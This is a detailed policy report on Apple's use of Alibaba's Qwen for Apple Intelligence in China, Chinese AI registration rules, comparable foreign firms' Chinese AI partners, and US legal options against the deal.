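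The difference also affects which remedies might work. A cheap and capable American open-weight model might persuade Airbnb to switch, but price was never Apple's problem in China. The pressure from publicity would also differ. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report that gives Airbnb as an example. Apple has already announced its use of Qwen, and Chinese customers will see the name on their phones.

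### Microsoft and ByteDance

Two days before the House report came out, Moolenaar objected to a deal that would supply American technology to a Chinese company. ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models, but Microsoft has the right to resell them and does not apply the same restrictions.

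The talks were about expanding an existing business. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that ByteDance was on course to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. The talks were unfinished on 19 November, according to *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (吕, 2026), which added that Microsoft believed ByteDance used the models mainly for tasks such as software development.

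"Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance," Moolenaar said in a statement from the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He pointed to Microsoft's contracts with the Pentagon and said leading American companies should not be "playing both sides of the U.S-China AI race". The committee asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing.

Microsoft's sales help China more directly than Apple's partnership does. ByteDance, which develops its own AI, can use models that OpenAI will not sell to most Chinese companies. Its programmers, including those who build its AI products, can work faster with them. The sales also create a risk of distillation. OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies are distilling its models, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), though The Information did not accuse ByteDance of doing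 so.

Microsoft's defenders could reply that ByteDance is paying an American company and coming to depend on American AI. That argument is reasonable if ByteDance uses the models only as tools, but it fails if ByteDance trains competing models on their answers, because the dependence would then be temporary.

Apple's arrangement gives Alibaba users and perhaps income, mostly in a market that American chatbots do not serve, but not this kind of access to an American model. Moolenaar's remark about playing both sides could also apply to Apple, though he was speaking only about Microsoft.

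## Whether foreign companies in China must use Chinese models

China's main AI rules don't limit companies to Chinese models, though the press often says that the law does. The rules require companies to register the models behind services for the public, and a foreign company can apply. In practice, most registered models have come from Chinese developers, and the best-known American chatbots aren't offered to the public there. Apple's registration in July 2026 is an important but partial exception, because Alibaba helped train the model.

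Techlicious, an American consumer technology site, wrote that month that generative AI services in China must "run on models and infrastructure built by locally licensed companies". MacRumors had written in 2025 that Apple "has to partner with a Chinese AI company". Both statements describe what Apple ended up doing more accurately than they describe the law. Techlicious's wording could be nearly right if "locally licensed" includes a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary, since Apple registered its own service through one in Shanghai.

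### What the written rules require

The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone, Chinese or foreign, who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data and base models (the general-purpose models on which companies build their services) "from lawful sources". The measures do not define a lawful source as a Chinese one.

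Two other articles of the measures set rules for foreign participation, which would make little sense if the government had banned foreign AI outright. One lets the CAC arrange to block a service offered from abroad if it breaks Chinese rules, and the other requires foreign investors in generative AI to follow the laws on foreign investment. The measures encourage home-grown algorithms, chips and software but don't require companies to use them.

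The measures also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Under these rules, a foreign bank's Shanghai office could therefore use an unregistered model for its own work. This exemption may also explain how ByteDance can buy access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft even though ChatGPT is not available to the public in China.

The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators have treated chatbots as such services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that separate rules on synthetic content impose the filing duty on both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service. Alibaba therefore has its own obligations when Qwen answers a question on an iPhone.

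The closest thing to a ban on foreign models is a rule in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Companies may not build a public service on another company's base model unless that model is registered, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains. The TC260 document also contains the keyword and refusal tests for political content. It is not a law, but SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that it sets the standard for the security assessment in the Interim Measures. A company that ignored it would have trouble registering.

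In principle, this clause treats unregistered Chinese and American models alike, but a Chinese developer can register its model at home, while an American developer with no Chinese business has little reason to try. Even Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, could not serve as the base for a public service unless a company got it registered.

The 2024 wording may not be current. The committee adopted a national standard to replace the document on 25 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and that standard has since come into force. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from a Georgetown University research center, says that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

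### Data transfers and telecoms licenses

Other laws make it hard to serve Chinese users from a data center abroad, even with a registered model. Rules from March 2024 require a company to pass a CAC security assessment if it sends abroad ordinary personal information about more than a million people, or sensitive information about more than 10,000, within a year. A million is only about 1 percent of the 95 million capable iPhones that Counterpoint Research estimated were in use in China.

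The transfer rules contain exemptions, including one for data needed to carry out a contract with the user, such as a booking at a foreign hotel. A company might argue that answering a user's question is a similar case. But a phone maker would take a considerable risk by building an assistant for millions of people on that argument. 快科技 reported in July 2026 that Apple Intelligence would store all related user data on servers in mainland China.

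These rules concern where data goes, regardless of which country the model comes from. An American model on a server in Shanghai would avoid the transfer problem, but a Chinese company sending the same requests to Singapore would not. A model that runs on the phone also avoids the problem, as long as the phone sends nothing abroad.

China has long limited foreign ownership of many online services to 50 percent, with exceptions in some pilot areas since 2024. An American company that wanted to run its own chatbot from Chinese servers could therefore need a telecoms license that is hard to get alone. This gives foreign companies a practical reason to let a local partner run the cloud service, as Apple does with iCloud. The ownership limit may also help explain why Apple's own registered service runs on the device, while Alibaba runs Qwen from its servers.

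### From the text to what regulators approve

The claim that foreign companies must use Chinese models combines several claims, some of which are better supported than others.

| Claim | Written rules | Practice by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A public AI service needs a registered model | Required, under the 2023 measures and the 2024 technical document | Chinese and foreign phone makers have all registered |
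| Only a Chinese company can register | No such rule in these texts | Apple and Samsung have registered services |
| A foreign company needs a Chinese AI partner | No such rule in these texts | Apple, Samsung and several foreign carmakers have one |
| American chatbots cannot serve the Chinese public | True if they are unregistered | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no public service in mainland China |

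The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision and do not list the grounds for refusal. Officials can therefore favor Chinese models without a rule requiring it, by leaving other applications unanswered. Reuters reported in August 2026, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that Apple would be the first foreign company approved to offer a proprietary AI model in China. If Reuters is right, no foreign company received such approval in the first three years of the measures.

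That suggests, but does not prove, that regulators rejected foreign models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google applied to register a chatbot. OpenAI blocks users in China, and Anthropic also excludes the country. Any American developer that applied would have to make its model refuse the questions the Chinese government wants refused, and then defend that decision at home. These companies are therefore absent partly by choice, although Chinese censorship is a large part of the reason.

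### The steps for an AI feature on a phone

Apple's case shows the application procedure fairly clearly. It begins with the provider's own security assessment. Under the 2024 document, the provider samples its training data and excludes sources with too much illegal material. If it uses foreign data, it should also include a reasonable amount of Chinese data. It then tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

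The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse everything connected with China. These requirements give a foreign company a reason to train a separate model, because one built mainly from American web pages could fail on both its answers and its training data.

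The application goes first to the regulator's local office. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, provincial offices pass applications to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service it accepts. Apple's number begins with "Shanghai", where the subsidiary that applied is based. 快科技 reported that the authorities completed Apple's filing on 8 July 2026, a week before the public announcement.

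The Guangzhou guide also describes a lighter procedure for companies that connect to someone else's registered model and offer its abilities to the public, such as a shop that runs a customer chatbot on Qwen. Apple went through the full filing, which suggests that the regulator saw Apple Intelligence as more than a way to access Qwen.

After the CAC filing, Apple needed the industry ministry to update each phone's network access license, and the license record now lists the phone's AI models. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the iPhone Duo's license renewal was completed on 29 September, 83 days after the CAC filing. The updated record contained three new filing numbers, for Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's image generator Tongyi Wanxiang.

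The ministry's record identifies each model by its CAC number, so the second approval depends on the first. Qwen's number contains the date 1 September 2023 and Tongyi Wanxiang's contains 9 October 2024, so Alibaba evidently began both filings long before Apple Intelligence was approved. One advantage of working with an established Chinese developer was that Apple could add models the regulator already knew.

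Approval for one device does not extend to a company's other products. On 9 November 2026, the CAC's Shanghai office announced that Apple had completed a further filing for iPads and Apple laptops, 凤凰网科技 reported. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) described the filing as covering the Mac, but the Chinese notice refers to laptops and does not mention desktop Macs or the Vision Pro headset. Alibaba's July statement had seemed to include both.

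Model updates are the least clear part of the process. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* describes continuing approvals, but the written rules don't clearly require permission for every improvement. The Interim Measures require companies to follow a procedure for changes to an algorithm filing, and under the 2024 document they should repeat their own security assessment after an important update. Regulators may demand more from Apple than the rules do, or the article may have simplified a requirement that applies only to major changes.

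A small correction to a model that summarizes notifications might need little more than an internal test. An assistant like Siri AI, which reads the screen and acts across several apps, would be a new service in most respects, so Apple would probably have to repeat much of the process.

### Apple's registration and whose model it covers

Apple's registration disproves the strictest version of the press claim, which is that Chinese rules allow only Chinese companies to provide AI. An Apple subsidiary is the registered provider of a service with its own filing, separate from Qwen's. Under such a rule, Apple could have offered only Qwen.

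The registration's implications for foreign models are less certain, because the companies have not disclosed whether the model that Alibaba helped train began as Apple's own or as Qwen. The full filing does not show which it was. The lighter procedure is for services that call a registered model directly, so a company that modified Qwen and installed the result on a phone might well need the full filing too.

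If Apple started from its own model, the registration shows that a foreign-designed model can pass registration after a company adapts it to Chinese data and content rules. If Apple started from Qwen, it shows only that a foreign company can register its own version of a Chinese model. Reuters's word "proprietary" fits the first possibility better, but a company can also own a product built on someone else's open-weight model.

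In either case, no foreign company has yet shown that it can register a model without Chinese help. This version of the press claim has held up best, but it describes only what companies have managed so far. Regulators could make it false by approving one application made without such help.

Samsung's registration casts doubt on Reuters's claim that Apple was first. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) reported that Samsung registered Galaxy AI, its equivalent of Apple Intelligence, on the same day as Apple. But 第一财经's *面壁智能与三星达成合作，MiniCPM系列端侧模型将搭载于三星手机上市* (2026) reported that several Samsung flagship phones would carry MiniCPM, a family of on-device models from the Chinese company ModelBest. If the Galaxy AI service that Samsung registered is based on MiniCPM, Apple could still be the first foreign company with a model of its own.

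### Ordinary regulation or trade politics

Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 and registered it in China more than 20 months later. Apple may have needed the time to adapt a new kind of product to strict and changing rules, or Beijing may have held up the approval because of its trade dispute with Washington.

The main evidence that trade politics delayed approval is a Financial Times report from June 2025. Citing people familiar with the matter, the paper reported that applications for the AI services Apple and Alibaba were developing had stalled at the CAC as tensions between the US and Chinese governments grew. MacRumors later repeated this explanation. The timing makes it plausible, since President Trump had sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods that spring and Apple was one of the American companies most exposed to Chinese retaliation.

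Apple's filing number includes the digits 20250616. If these stand for 16 June 2025, as similar digits in other filing numbers suggest, something happened to the application less than two weeks after the Financial Times report. That cannot be the date Apple first approached the regulator if the newspaper was right that an application had already stalled. It might be the date the Shanghai office formally accepted the paperwork. The review would then have taken almost 13 months and continued, at least formally, during the supposed freeze. This is only a possibility, because no official explanation of the number is available.

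Apple waited about eight more months for approval after the tariff truce of autumn 2025, which counts against a purely political explanation. If the tariff dispute had been the only obstacle, the approval should have come sooner. But Beijing may have wanted something else from Washington, or may have preferred to keep the approval in reserve.

The case for ordinary regulation is stronger than much of the English-language coverage suggests. The CAC first cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones in July 2026, when it listed seven phone makers' services, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Earlier notices had no such category, and *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (李, 2026) points out that the new entries named the brand of phone on which each model could run.

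Regulators had reason to treat on-device models differently from cloud chatbots. A chatbot's provider can block a new phrase within minutes because conversations pass through its servers, while a model on a phone can answer offline. In October 2025, 赛迪研究院 (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, published *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究*, a report on the security risks of on-device models. It called for new laws, standards, company controls and user education, which suggests that officials were still deciding how to supervise on-device AI a year after Apple's American launch.

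China also introduced the new national standard and a requirement to label AI-generated content in 2025, and the Han Kun lawyers list further measures in 2026 on AI that interacts like a person. Reuters attributed the delay after February 2025 to Apple's work to adapt its features to Chinese regulations and did not mention tariffs.

The accidental release in March 2026 weakly supports this explanation. The features were reportedly ready by then, but City News Service reported that they appeared to use Google's reverse image search, which China blocks. Users also posted screenshots in which the assistant said it was based on Baidu's Ernie model. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, and Apple may have released the wrong build. Even so, at least one part of the released software was unsuitable for China only three and a half months before the approval.

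The Chinese phone makers are the best evidence against the regulatory explanation. According to a self-published post on the Chinese portal Sina, AI from Huawei, vivo and Oppo was already in use before the July registrations, and Apple was the last major brand to complete the process. If on-device models needed a new kind of approval, regulators seem to have let domestic companies sell AI phones while the market was developing, whereas Apple either had to wait or chose to. The domestic companies may have relied on cloud models they had already registered, so regulators did not necessarily treat Apple unequally, but the delay harmed those companies much less than it harmed Apple.

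Regulators were probably not simply hostile to foreign brands, because Samsung had been selling phones with Baidu's AI in China since January 2024. Apple differed from Samsung in two ways that could matter. It is American, which supports the political explanation, and it wanted to use its own models, which supports the regulatory one.

Regulation probably accounts for more of the wait than politics does. It explains why seven companies received clearance together, why the truce did not bring a quick approval, and why Apple needed further permissions after July. Politics is still a credible explanation for the months lost in 2025. The two are also hard to separate because the system has no deadlines, so an official worried about relations with Washington can simply delay a difficult case.

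### How other foreign companies have managed

In China, Samsung and three foreign carmakers have turned to Chinese models for assistants or other AI features that use something else abroad. The carmakers' entries are based on their announcements or published terms at the time.

| Company | Chinese model or partner | When it became public | What it does | What the company uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
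| Samsung | Baidu's Ernie; ModelBest's MiniCPM | January 2024; July 2026 | Search, notes and the Bixby assistant; on-device AI | Google's Gemini and Samsung's own models |
| Mercedes-Benz | ByteDance's Doubao | August 2024 | In-car voice assistant | Models from Google, and from OpenAI through Microsoft |
| BMW | Alibaba's Qwen; DeepSeek | March and April 2025 | In-car voice assistant | Amazon's Alexa technology |
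| Tesla | ByteDance's Doubao; DeepSeek | August 2025 | Voice commands; general conversation | Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI |

Samsung is the closest comparison to Apple. In July 2026, ifeng (凤凰网) carried a report that Baidu's models help run two features on Samsung phones in China: a note-taking assistant and Circle to Search, which lets users look up whatever they circle on the screen. Samsung's assistant, Bixby, uses Baidu to read documents and search the web. The two companies have worked together on Samsung's flagships from the Galaxy S24 to the S26. Google, Samsung's usual partner, does not offer Gemini in mainland China, so Samsung could not have used it there.

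Samsung brought AI phones to China almost three years before Apple by accepting Baidu's model from the start. It did not need to wait for the CAC to create an on-device category, presumably because Baidu's model was already registered and much of the work could happen on Baidu's servers. Apple waited longer because it put more of its own technology on the phone.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave their Chinese partners a larger role in their assistants than Apple gives Alibaba. BMW said it would use Alibaba's technology in the Neue Klasse, its new generation of electric cars, in models built in China from 2026. A month later it said it would also add DeepSeek to new cars there. Neither company could rely on the technology it used abroad, because Alexa and the American chatbots have no consumer service in mainland China.

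When Tesla began putting Grok into American cars in July 2025, its cars in China had no comparable assistant. The following month, terms on its Chinese website listed Doubao for commands such as setting the navigation or the temperature, and DeepSeek for conversation. Musk controls both Tesla and the developer of Grok, so Tesla had a strong commercial reason to use Grok everywhere. Tesla is therefore the clearest example of a foreign company using Chinese models because its preferred model was unavailable.

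The German companies' decisions are harder to interpret. They compete in China with carmakers that offer capable assistants, and they need software that understands dialects and works with Chinese maps, music and payment services. They might have chosen Doubao or Qwen even if Gemini had been available, just as Airbnb uses Qwen in the United States without being required to.

Apple combined the two approaches: it replaced ChatGPT with Qwen and left Siri AI and Image Playground out of the first release. Apple had more to gain from waiting than the other companies in this comparison, because a modified version of its own suite lets it keep more control over how the iPhone works.

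### What dependence costs a company

A foreign company that sells AI products in China has to do some of its engineering twice. Apple needs to test its China model, Qwen and Baidu's image search with its own software, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier makes a major change. It also has to investigate separately any fault that appears only in China. Apple can afford this extra work, but a smaller company might leave out an AI feature instead.

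A Chinese partner also saves a foreign company work. Techlicious argued that Apple could reach Chinese users faster through Alibaba and Baidu than by building its own infrastructure to meet Chinese rules. Samsung's early launch is good evidence for this. The drawbacks of depending on a partner should therefore be weighed against those of entering the market alone, which might be greater. For a cloud service, entering alone might be legally impossible.

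Delay can hurt a company even when its sales hold up, as Apple's did. While mainland users waited for the first Apple Intelligence features, Apple's engineers moved on to Siri AI. If each generation needs a similar review, Chinese users could remain a generation behind. The second review may be quicker now that the on-device category exists. iPads and laptops were registered four months after the iPhone, which is mildly encouraging, although they may use much the same models as the iPhone.

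The last drawback comes from the partner's duties under Chinese law. If officials suspended Qwen or ordered a change in its answers, Apple could not overrule them. It also could not quickly bring in a replacement, because the new model would have to be registered and the industry ministry would probably have to add the model's number to the license for each phone.

BMW and Tesla have reduced this risk by using two Chinese suppliers. Apple has Baidu as a second partner, and Apple's own model would keep the basic features working if Qwen became unavailable. A second supplier protects a company against a technical failure or a commercial dispute. It offers much less protection against the CAC, because the CAC supervises Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and now also Apple's Shanghai subsidiary.

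## What the US government could do about the deal

The US government can stop Apple from working with Alibaba because Apple, as an American company, is subject to US law even in China. Doing so would probably require a new law or a presidential order under emergency powers, and the government has not taken either step. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, Apple's two Chinese AI partners, to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing restricts what the Pentagon can buy but does not make the iPhone deal illegal.

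### What came of the 2025 discussions

In 2025 the Trump administration discussed a much harsher step, barring Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies from doing business with American ones. The New York Times report, reproduced in ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025), does not name the list that officials had in mind. Most of the government's lists of Chinese companies do not bar them from doing business with American companies. The Treasury's main sanctions list comes closest, since Americans may not deal with a company on it without permission.

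The administration has not publicly taken that step. The Pentagon gave Alibaba the designation a year later, so the government treats the company as a military risk in Pentagon purchasing. But American regulators have also approved shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to buyers that include Alibaba.

### Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's list

The 1260H list is named after the section of the defense act for fiscal year 2021 that requires the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Pentagon first named Alibaba and Baidu on 13 February 2026, then withdrew the list minutes later without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). President Trump was expecting to visit China in April, so diplomacy is a plausible reason for the withdrawal.

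The government put both companies back on the list on 8 June, when it released the *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which the Federal Register formally published two days later. Alibaba's American shares fell only about 1 percent that afternoon (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because the February episode had given investors time to prepare.

The notice gives the same two reasons for listing each company. According to the notice, both are indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, and both contribute to military-civil fusion because they are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the civilian ministry that licenses Apple's phones. The notice does not mention the military operations alleged in the 2025 White House memo. The law requires the Pentagon to publish only the unclassified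 part of the list, so officials may have evidence they have not made public.

Alibaba sued on 23 June in federal court in San Jose, arguing that the designation had "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not used a fair process (Tang 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

So far Alibaba has won only on a side issue, a separate law that bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that use the same lobbying firms as a listed company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban*, reported in early July that a judge had restored Alibaba's access to lobbyists while considering whether the ban was constitutional. On 26 October the court granted a preliminary injunction against enforcing the ban over Alibaba's lobbyists.

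Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) described the case as a test of Washington's ability to limit Chinese companies' activities. But the injunction left Alibaba on the blacklist (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). Baptista and Chen discuss lawsuits over the list but do not mention one by Baidu.

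Two other cases give Alibaba some hope. In August a federal court blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, while the company's suit continues. The same month an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the drone maker DJI's case. According to Baptista and Chen, the appeals court saw merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support part of the Pentagon's reasoning. The published case against Alibaba is only two sentences long, so a judge could have similar doubts.

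### What the listing restricts

*Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main restrictions apply to military purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy anything that includes a listed company's goods or services. Its contractors also need a waiver to use a listed company's AI in their work for the Pentagon. A contractor can still use Qwen in its other business, and Apple can still offer it to customers in China.

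The 2027 rule gives Apple a reason to keep Qwen off American iPhones, because a phone with a built-in Alibaba service might become ineligible for military purchase. Qwen on Chinese iPhones should not affect sales to the military, but the Pentagon has not decided how far the rule will apply to a product's components, and iPhones in both countries share an operating system.

A Pentagon listing alone has not ended Apple's business with other Chinese companies. The Pentagon listed Tencent in 2025, and Apple still offers Tencent's WeChat app in its App Store. A listing puts mostly reputational pressure on private companies. Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, called the June designations "a warning to American businesses", according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). Critics of the Apple deal can now also cite a formal finding against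 Alibaba.

Even these limited restrictions probably drew retaliation. On 22 June 2026 China's commerce and finance ministries announced measures against 56 American entities, which Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) called a likely response to the expanded list. Barring private dealings with Alibaba would probably provoke a stronger response, and Apple would be an obvious target.

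### The Entity List and technical help

The Pentagon's list restricts what the military buys from a company. Under the Commerce Department's Entity List, anyone supplying a listed company with American goods, software or technology needs a license, which the department can refuse. Buying from the company usually remains legal. The memory maker YMTC is on both lists, as Stan reported, but in the summer of 2026 no rule stopped Apple from buying its standard memory chips.

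If the Commerce Department added Alibaba to the Entity List, Apple could still receive answers from Qwen, but it would need to be more careful about what it gave Alibaba, such as unpublished software or technical instructions for connecting Qwen to Siri. Apple could avoid some of the difficulty by publishing the instructions, because the export rules generally do not cover published technology.

The listing would hurt Alibaba far more by threatening its supply of American chips, which it needs to train and run its models. It would also strain the trade truce with China. In September 2025 the department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, adding an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. Beijing retaliated, according to Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. After Trump and Xi met that October, the department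 suspended the rule for a year and paused export control actions affecting China. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips shows that the pause did not rule out all new controls.

Export controls can affect the partnership even if Alibaba stays off the Entity List. American law restricts sending a range of hardware, software and technology to military users in China. Kobes and colleagues describe being on the Pentagon's list as a red flag that requires suppliers to investigate, although it does not prove that a company is a military user. They warn that the risk extends to research collaborations and to specifications for custom-made products.

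That warning applies to the China-only model that Alibaba reportedly helped Apple train. Since June, Apple has needed to check Alibaba's status before sending it anything covered by the export rules. Most of the reported help went from Alibaba to Apple, and these rules do not restrict help in that direction. If Apple also taught Alibaba how to fit a capable model onto a phone, the government would have a stronger case for intervening.

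The Commerce Department can also notify an individual company by letter that it needs a license for particular exports, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. A letter to Apple could limit its technical help to Alibaba without affecting the rest of Alibaba's business. This would be the most precise use of the existing powers, but officials would need to know what technology Apple shares.

### Investment rules and foreign technology in the United States

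Treasury rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced technologies, including some AI. They cover equity stakes, joint ventures and some loans. As far as is publicly known, Apple and Alibaba have a commercial contract and Apple has not invested in Alibaba, so the rules do not apply to the deal. They might apply if the companies set up a joint venture to develop models.

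The Treasury can also bar Americans from trading the shares of companies on a separate list. The COINS Act, part of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, requires the president to report every two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's list also belong on this one, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Adding Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would hurt American investors and probably lower its share price, but it would not stop Apple from using Qwen.

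Rules on foreign technology are better suited to keeping Qwen out of the United States than to stopping Apple from using it in China. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions involving foreign adversaries' communications technology if they endanger American networks or national security. It used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese software in cars sold there. The government could argue that the order's broad language on national security also covers Apple's work in China. That argument would be harder to win for a phone sold and used in Shanghai, because the earlier cases involved products in the United States.

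### Emergency powers

The president's emergency economic powers are the government's broadest option. A 1977 law lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and prohibit Americans from dealing with a foreign company. Such an order could apply to Apple's contract wherever customers use the phones.

The first Trump administration came close to testing whether the US government could restrict an app on iPhones in China. In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on transactions related to WeChat, which many people in China rely on for messages and payments. The order was worded so broadly that Apple might have had to remove the app from its Chinese store. The Commerce Department then confined the restrictions to the United States, a federal judge blocked them, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021. The courts never decided whether the government could have enforced the order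 against Apple in China.

Apple or Alibaba could also challenge an order against Qwen with a legal argument that succeeded against Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok. The 1977 law exempts the exchange of "informational materials", and the companies could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify. The government could reply that it was restricting a commercial service.

| Power | What it restricts | Would it stop Qwen on Chinese iPhones? | Likely cost |
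|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | Mainly Pentagon purchases | No | Chinese retaliation, which has already begun |
| Entity List | American goods, software and technology sent to a listed company | Not directly | Lost chip sales and a weaker trade truce |
| Controls on military users | Certain exports to military users | Only if the service depended on controlled technology from Apple | Legal checks and slower development |
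| Outbound investment rules | Stakes, joint ventures and some loans | No, on the known terms | Little for this deal |
| Foreign technology rules | Risky technology from foreign adversaries, mainly in the United States | Probably not | Low if used only in the United States |
| Emergency powers | Almost any dealing with a foreign company | Yes, if the order survived in court | Retaliation and serious harm to Apple in China |

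Washington's routine powers therefore give it little hold over software on Chinese iPhones, but its emergency powers give it more. It can also put informal pressure on Apple, because Apple depends on it for other things, including relief from tariffs on products it makes abroad. Informal pressure led Apple to drop YMTC's chips in 2022, although Qwen would be harder to replace.

### Bills and the next Congress

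A proposal by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, comes closest of any bill to affecting the deal. It would direct the government to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American AI models, and to consider sanctioning them through the Entity List or emergency powers, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Alibaba would be an obvious candidate, because three American security agencies accused it of such copying in September. But the draft that Bloomberg saw in April would not require sanctions, so the administration could still leave Apple's contract alone.

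Other bills would affect Alibaba less directly or not at all:

- The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar introduced with Raja Krishnamoorthi, would restrict federal agencies' use of Chinese AI, MeriTalk reported. It would not stop a private company from using Qwen.
- Bills to tighten controls on AI chips could reduce the computing power available to Alibaba. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said that two of them had broad bipartisan support but had not become law.
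- The House-passed bill on remote access to chips would make it harder for Alibaba to train models in foreign data centers.

Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The annual defense act is a likely place for new restrictions, since Congress used it to create the Pentagon's list and later to add the purchasing bans, the lobbying rule and the limits on contractors' AI.

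Democrats, who won control of both houses in November 2026 and take over in January, are unlikely to be much friendlier to the deal. Krishnamoorthi, its sharpest known critic in Congress, and Chuck Schumer, who helped lead the senators' letter on memory chips, are both Democrats. Trump can still veto legislation, and overriding him would take many Republican votes.

The change may matter more for investigations. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the Republican-led inquiry into Chinese AI concerned American companies' consumer platforms. The inquiry did not examine the iPhone deal. Democratic chairs could demand Apple's contract and question its executives under oath. If the House renews the committee, Ro Khanna, its senior Democrat, would be a natural candidate to lead it. He represents the part of Silicon Valley where Apple has its headquarters,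 which could make him more receptive to Apple's arguments.

### Who would gain if Washington blocked the deal

Blocking the deal would help Huawei, but probably less than the deal's defenders suggest. Apple's sales in China grew strongly before it had any AI features there. Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, told the New York Times in 2025 that iPhone users could download AI apps themselves if Apple lost Alibaba. "People will still buy their phones, but it will make it harder," he said. Huawei would also share any customers Apple lost with Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers.

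Without the deal, Chinese AI companies would lose little as a group, because most iPhone users would download the Qwen app or use another Chinese chatbot. Alibaba would lose its prominent place on the iPhone and any payments from Apple. The Chinese government would still supervise the chatbots people used.

The damage to Apple would depend on what the ban covered. If it covered only Qwen, Apple could in theory keep the features that run on its own model. But Alibaba helped train that model and may supply the security mechanism that Apple's beta software described as required in China. A ban on all technical cooperation could therefore stop updates or force Apple to withdraw the whole suite until it found another local company and got new approvals. Baidu would be an awkward replacement because the Pentagon has listed it too.

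A ban on all dealings with Alibaba would affect much more than Qwen, because Apple also sells iPhones through Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, and distributes Alibaba's apps. Losing those would help Huawei far more than losing Qwen would. Apple could also face penalties in China for obeying the ban, because a 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue businesses that carry out foreign sanctions against them. Defenders of the deal therefore have a stronger case against sanctions on Alibaba as a company than against a narrow ban on Qwen.

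### Limited measures and a full ban

Disclosure would be the least burdensome option and could begin without a new law. A congressional committee could ask Apple for the contract and issue a subpoena if it refused. The most useful details would be the payment terms, the rules on storing requests, any technology Apple gives Alibaba, and any promises Apple made to Chinese regulators. Apple could provide them confidentially to protect its commercial secrets. Officials could then judge whether they had a reason to use stronger powers, though disclosure itself would not restrain Alibaba or the Chinese state. Apple's executives could not answer questions about most of these details in 2025, but they should be able to now that the deal is signed and the release is imminent.

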